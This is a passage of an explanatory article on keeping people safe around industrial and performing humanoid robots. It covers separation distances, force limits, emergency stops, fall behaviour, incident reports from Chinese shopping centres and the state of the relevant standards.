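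For short visits, many factories rely on an interlocked gate, which stops the robot when somebody opens it. Posch points out that both Kenji Urada and the American die-cast operator bypassed such a gate by crossing the barrier elsewhere. The gate also doesn't protect people who shut it behind them, as the worker troubleshooting a laser did in 2019. Closing the gate should therefore never start the robot. The start button should be outside, where the person pressing it can see the whole cell. Some factories also use a single key for the gate and the robot's power, so whoever goes in carries the key and nobody outside can start the robot.

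Some faults appear only while the machine is running, so industrial robots have a manual mode for examining them from inside the work area. This mode conventionally limits the arm to 25 cm per second and lets it move only while the person inside holds a switch halfway down. The arm stops if the person lets go or squeezes harder. The carriage in Dunedin was hardly faster than this, so low speed alone offers little protection. The switch matters more because it gives the person at risk control over the movement.

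Most of the American deaths in Layne's count happened during maintenance, which suggests that lockout addresses a large share of them. The count doesn't compare factories with and without lockout, so it can't show how many lives the procedure saves. The reasoning for lockout is still strong, because a motor with no energy can't start.

### How far away should spectators stand?

ISO 13855, a standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), gives the minimum distance between a sensor that detects people and the nearest point the machine can reach:

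S = K × T + C

K is the person's approach speed, which the standard sets at 1.6 metres per second for walking. T is the time from detection until the machine stops. C allows for how far a hand can pass the sensor before the sensor reacts. For a light curtain, a row of beams that triggers a stop when somebody breaks one, C is 8 × (d − 14) millimetres, where d is the width of the smallest object the curtain reliably detects. If d is 30 millimetres, C is 128 millimetres, or about 0.13 metres.

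Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, describe how engineers at Siemens put a Unitree G1 in a small work cell with a light curtain and timed each stage of a stop. The robot itself needed 0.3 to 1.0 seconds to come to a balanced halt, and they give a worst case of about 1.1 seconds for the whole chain. (Their figures add up to nearly 1.3 seconds if the wireless message takes the longest time the system allows.) With 1.1 seconds,

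S = 1.6 × 1.1 + 0.13 ≈ 1.9 metres

That would do for a machine bolted to the floor. A humanoid can also kick and walk towards the person. If its leg reaches 0.6 metres and it walks at 0.5 metres per second until it stops, the distance from its body grows to

1.89 + 0.6 + 0.5 × 1.1 ≈ 3.0 metres

The table uses the same allowances but changes the approach speed or the stopping time. The child's speed, the staff's delay and the length of the routine are assumptions.

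| Situation | Approach speed | Total stopping time | Distance from the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| An adult walks through the light curtain | 1.6 m/s | 1.1 s | 3.0 m |
| A child runs through it | 3.0 m/s | 1.1 s | 4.6 m |
| Staff keep watch instead and take a second longer | 1.6 m/s | 2.1 s | 5.1 m |
| The robot finishes a ten-second routine before it stops | 1.6 m/s | 10 s | 22 m |

The last row resembles a real case from March 2026, when four humanoids were performing on a stage in a shopping centre in Linyi, in China's Shandong province. Staff had put up a cordon and repeatedly warned people to stay back, but a boy crossed it and a robot's leg hit him during a martial-arts routine. Yicai's *机器人表演伤人，谁该为安全兜底？* (2026) quotes someone at the rental company saying that the robot couldn't promptly interrupt a routine once it had received the command. With such a robot, a cordon that anyone can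 step over would have to be impractically far away, so the show needs a barrier that physically keeps people out.

When spectators stand behind a solid barrier, their speed no longer matters, but the robot can still walk or fall towards them. If staff take a second to react and the robot takes another to stop, a robot moving at 0.5 metres per second covers one metre. A G1 can then fall its own height of 1.3 metres, so it could reach people 2.3 metres away unless the barrier is strong enough to hold it.

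A fall of this kind injured a woman at a shopping centre in Hunan province. Beijing Daily's *机器人双节"上岗"成流量担当* (2026) reports that a dancing robot walked towards the audience without warning and toppled forwards, cutting her nose as she shielded her four-year-old daughter. She said there was no hard barrier and no safety officer stepped in. The space behind the front row matters too. In the Chengdu accident of February 2026, the elderly spectator tried to back away from the robot but couldn't because of the crowd behind, according to Sing Tao Headline's *机械人成都商场表演酿意外* (2026).

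Even a quick stop would come too late for somebody already within range of a kick. A foot moving at 10 metres per second covers 60 centimetres in 0.06 seconds. The shortest delays that Ding and colleagues list between the light curtain and the robot's software add up to 0.065 seconds, so the foot would land before the robot began to stop. Their one-second figure also comes from a robot that was walking and handling small objects. Stopping a kick may take longer, because a robot with one leg in the air must put it down before it can stand still.

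In Yicai's article, Zhou Di, an engineer on a Chinese government panel of experts, recommends hard barriers for any routine with kicks or arm swings. His advice rests on engineering judgement and a few incidents. In one mildly encouraging case, at a Beijing shopping centre where customers pay to steer robots, somebody pressed the wrong button and a robot dog leapt forward. The children at the fence jumped back in fright, but nobody was hurt.

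### How hard may a robot touch someone?

Some factory robots work beside people without a fence, so the rules limit how hard they may hit or squeeze a person. These limits used to be in a separate specification, ISO/TS 15066. The Robot Report explains that the 2025 revision of ISO 10218, the main standard for industrial robots, incorporated that specification's safety requirements for such robots. According to IBF Solutions, a consultancy on machine safety, pressure limits matter most for sharp edges, and force limits usually matter for broad contact, such as a padded arm against a shoulder.

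The 2016 edition of ISO/TS 15066 allowed a robot to squeeze a person's abdomen with a force of up to 110 newtons, or to hit it briefly with up to twice that. The limit for the face was 65 newtons, with no higher limit for a brief blow. These limits are for adult workers, and a child would presumably need lower ones.

The gentlest G1 kick estimated earlier exerts about 520 newtons on a stomach. To bring the average force down to 220 newtons over the same 5 centimetres, the energy has to fall to

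220 × 0.05 = 11 joules

which for a 2.1 kg shin and foot means a speed of

√(2 × 11 ÷ 2.1) ≈ 3.2 metres per second

The limit applies to the peak force, which is higher than the average force, so the safe speed is even lower. A G1 that kept to the limit couldn't perform the fast kicks shown in its advertisements.

A torque limit is one way to slow the leg. A motor's work is its torque multiplied by the angle it turns through, so half the torque over the same swing gives the foot roughly half the energy. Zhou says many shows leave out this reduction because it makes the performance less impressive. A strict limit could also prevent hard kicks but cause more falls, because a robot that stumbles may need all its torque to stay upright. It would be better to limit torque during the routine and allow full torque only for balance, though a fault in the balance software could then trigger full torque.

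Soft covers have reduced the pressure of a robot's impact in tests. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Responsive Materials Enhance Humanoid Safety*, covered a 42 kg humanoid with a material that is flexible in normal use and stiffens on impact. When the robot's arm struck a punching bag, the cover reduced the peak pressure by 59%, from 19.4 to 8.0 megapascals. In a separate test, the researchers dropped a 5 kg weight from one metre onto samples of the material. Increasing the thickness from 6 to 12 millimetres cut the peak force from 25.8 to 11.2 kilonewtons.

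However, the padded arm's 8.0 megapascals is still almost three times the old specification's pressure limit for a brief blow to the abdomen, which works out at 2.8 megapascals. A punching bag is a crude stand-in for a person, and the researchers, several of whom work for the manufacturer EngineAI, didn't test a kick. The covers would probably make accidents less severe, but they don't justify removing the barrier.

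### Why is an emergency stop hard for a robot that balances?

When somebody presses the emergency stop on a typical factory machine, switches cut power to the motors and the machine stops. Engineers can calculate how reliable this is. Ding and colleagues cite a Siemens example in which a pair of such switches has about 1.45 dangerous failures per billion hours.

A walking humanoid falls if it loses power. Stopping it with the power on depends on its balance software, which may be the part that has failed. Kiến Thức, a Vietnamese news site, describes the same dilemma in its report on the shop robot in Saratov. Ding and colleagues call it the "fail-passive gap", because under the usual standards a machine without power counts as safe. They could assess the light curtain and the safety computer in their cell by standard methods, but nobody has established a failure rate for the G1's balance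 software.

The best way to stop a robot depends on what it is doing when somebody presses the stop button. Cutting the power is the better choice if the robot is lying on the floor or hanging from a frame, like the H1s that thrashed in 2025, because it can't fall far. For a robot on its feet, researchers are working on ways to decide between standing still and falling in a controlled way.

*Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (Long, Abbeel and colleagues, 2026) describes a policy trained to bring a G1 humanoid to a standstill and two networks trained to predict whether it will succeed. The robot tries to stop on its feet only if both networks have predicted success at each of the last five readings, which cover about a tenth of a second. Otherwise it switches its joints to damping, so they resist movement but no longer hold the robot up.

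In simulation, the policy stopped the robot safely from 96.4% of 179,650 starting positions, taken from recordings of human movement that it hadn't trained on. Stopping became much harder at speeds of around 2 to 3 metres per second. In situations like those in training, the networks approved 31 of the 797 stops that failed, or 3.9%. On the unfamiliar movements, a combined check approved 18.5% of the stops that failed.

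The tests on a real G1 are harder to interpret. The researchers tried each of five movements 30 times, and the hardest failed 28 times. For the second hardest, the paper reports one failure in 30 in one sentence and a 50% failure rate in the next. The researchers also hadn't recorded the robot's posture, so they inferred the falls from the networks' own output. The tests are therefore a weak check on whether the networks were right.

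In *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a monitor to warn before a safe stop becomes impossible. On movements recorded from a real G1, it flagged 94.1% of the unsafe moments, but also 30% of the safe ones. The stops themselves were simulated. Many of the dangerous moments came while the robot was picking up or putting down an object, when a sudden stop could swing its upper body into something.

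Detecting over 99% of unsafe states probably doesn't show that a monitor meets the demands of SIL 2, an industrial grade of reliability, although Sun and colleagues argue that it does. Such grades also have to account for failures of the sensors and the computer, and at the setting that reached 99% in simulation, the team's monitor recognised only 62% of the safe states. Ding and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the monitor, write that a monitor trained on data can't by itself provide the evidence needed for certification.

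If a robot can't avoid falling, going limp is a poor response. *Unified Humanoid Fall-Safety Policy from a Few Demonstrations* (2025) compared several ways for a G1 to fall and found the hardest impacts when its motors produced no torque. In *SafeFall*, Meng, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a G1 to protect itself as it fell, and report that the peak contact force was 68.3% lower than in an unprotected fall. But the training measured damage to the robot, penalising blows to the head and hands far more than blows to the torso. It also encouraged the robot to roll, which could carry it into somebody standing nearby.

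The German company Neura Robotics has considered bystanders in designing how its 80 kg humanoid falls. Its founder says the robot first tries to recover its balance and, if it can't, collapses onto itself, according to Mint's *The quest to make humanoid robots safe enough for humans*. A controlled crouch makes sense because a robot that folds at the knees and hips should come down close to its own feet. However, the founder's description isn't test evidence, and a crouch needs working motors.

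A tether can hold up a robot even when everything else has failed. It must be slack while a balance policy is running, because a taut one can cause the thrashing described earlier. The slack has to be small, however. Suppose a three-metre rope hangs from a point 2.9 metres above the robot's shoulders. The robot can then move sideways by

√(3.0² − 2.9²) ≈ 0.77 metres

before the rope tightens, so 10 centimetres of slack allow 77 centimetres of drift. A tether may also do little about kicks. Its use rests on engineering judgement, and the July 2025 film, in which the whole apparatus crashed down, is a reminder that the frame has to withstand a thrashing robot.

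### Before the software starts, and when the signal drops

The thrashing H1s suggest a set of checks before anyone starts a learned policy:

- The feet are on the floor and carry most of the robot's weight.
- The trunk is upright, and the joint readings match the robot's visible posture.
- The program about to run is the one the team intended to run.
- Nobody is within reach, including the operator.
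- Somebody has tested the stop button that day.

The software can run the first two checks automatically and block startup if either fails. On a robot without foot sensors, a person has to confirm that the feet are down.

Starting with the motors at low stiffness limits the damage if the team has missed something. At a tenth of the stiffness in the earlier knee example, the commanded torque falls from 300 newton-metres to 30. A robot can't carry its own weight at that setting, so the team has to start with the frame supporting it and raise the stiffness in steps. No measurements show that this reduces injuries, but it takes only a few minutes.

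A robot under remote control also needs a safe response to a lost signal. In the Siemens cell, the robot stops and stands still if it receives no message from the safety computer within a timeout of up to 192 milliseconds. Ding and colleagues interrupted the signal in four different ways, three times each, and the G1 reached a balanced standstill within 0.5 to 1.3 seconds every time. These twelve successes are encouraging, but by the exact form of the rule of three, the failure rate could still be as high as 22%. After any stop, the robot stays still until a person resets it, so it can't start moving again just because the signal has returned.

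Standing still is a sensible response on a flat floor but might be wrong on a staircase. During a show, the response also has to interrupt the stored routine, which may otherwise run to its end without any signal.

Access to the controls also needs limits, since outsiders can take over some Unitree robots. The owner can change default passwords, install security updates and make the robot accept commands only from its own handset. Where visitors may steer the robot, as at the Beijing shopping centre, disabling jumps and kicks on their handsets would also be sensible.

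### What do the rules require?

The current standards don't suit a dancing humanoid well. ISO 10218:2025 covers industrial robots and the cells around them. ANSI, the American standards institute, says the new edition adds cybersecurity requirements and a method for measuring the maximum force of one class of robots. But according to a proposal submitted to ISO, ISO 10218 doesn't address the risks of a robot that moves around, and the standard for driverless trucks excludes machines that have to balance actively.

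ISO 25785-1 is supposed to fill that gap. It covers industrial robots that actively balance on legs or wheels. According to ISO, it was still a committee draft in mid-2026, and Mint reports that publication is expected by mid-2028. DIN, the German standards body, records that a European version has been in preparation since January 2026. Even when finished, the standard will apply to industrial sites, not shopping centres.

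ISO 13482 is the closest match for a robot in a shop. It covers service robots for personal and commercial use and accounts for physical contact with people. The current edition dates from 2014, and a final draft of its replacement was in the approval phase in mid-2026.

China has started to regulate robot shows. In August 2026 a development zone in Beijing issued its first permits for commercial robot performances, to three companies. According to People's Daily's *具身机器人演出有了"入场凭证"* (2026), a permit holder must have a trained safety officer present, register every show and submit its content for review. Cameras monitor the venue, and the robot's operating data go to the authorities in real time. Yicai adds that fixed venues will have an electronic fence to keep the robot inside the performance area. Elsewhere, a former rental operator told Yicai, people need no licence to operate a robot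 in public and can learn in an hour or two.

National rules are less advanced. Beijing Daily reports that a draft plan from China's industry ministry calls for at least 100 key standards for humanoids by 2028, including some on safety. The ministry has also proposed a mandatory ethics standard. According to Global Times' *China's MIIT proposes mandatory ethics standard*, it would limit emotional dependence on robots and give each one a tamper-proof identifier, which could help investigators. The article mentions no minimum distance between a robot and its audience.

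The European Union's Machinery Regulation leaves exhibitors to decide how far to keep the public from a machine that doesn't yet comply. In the United States, OSHA's rules protect employees, so they would cover the robot's operator but not spectators.
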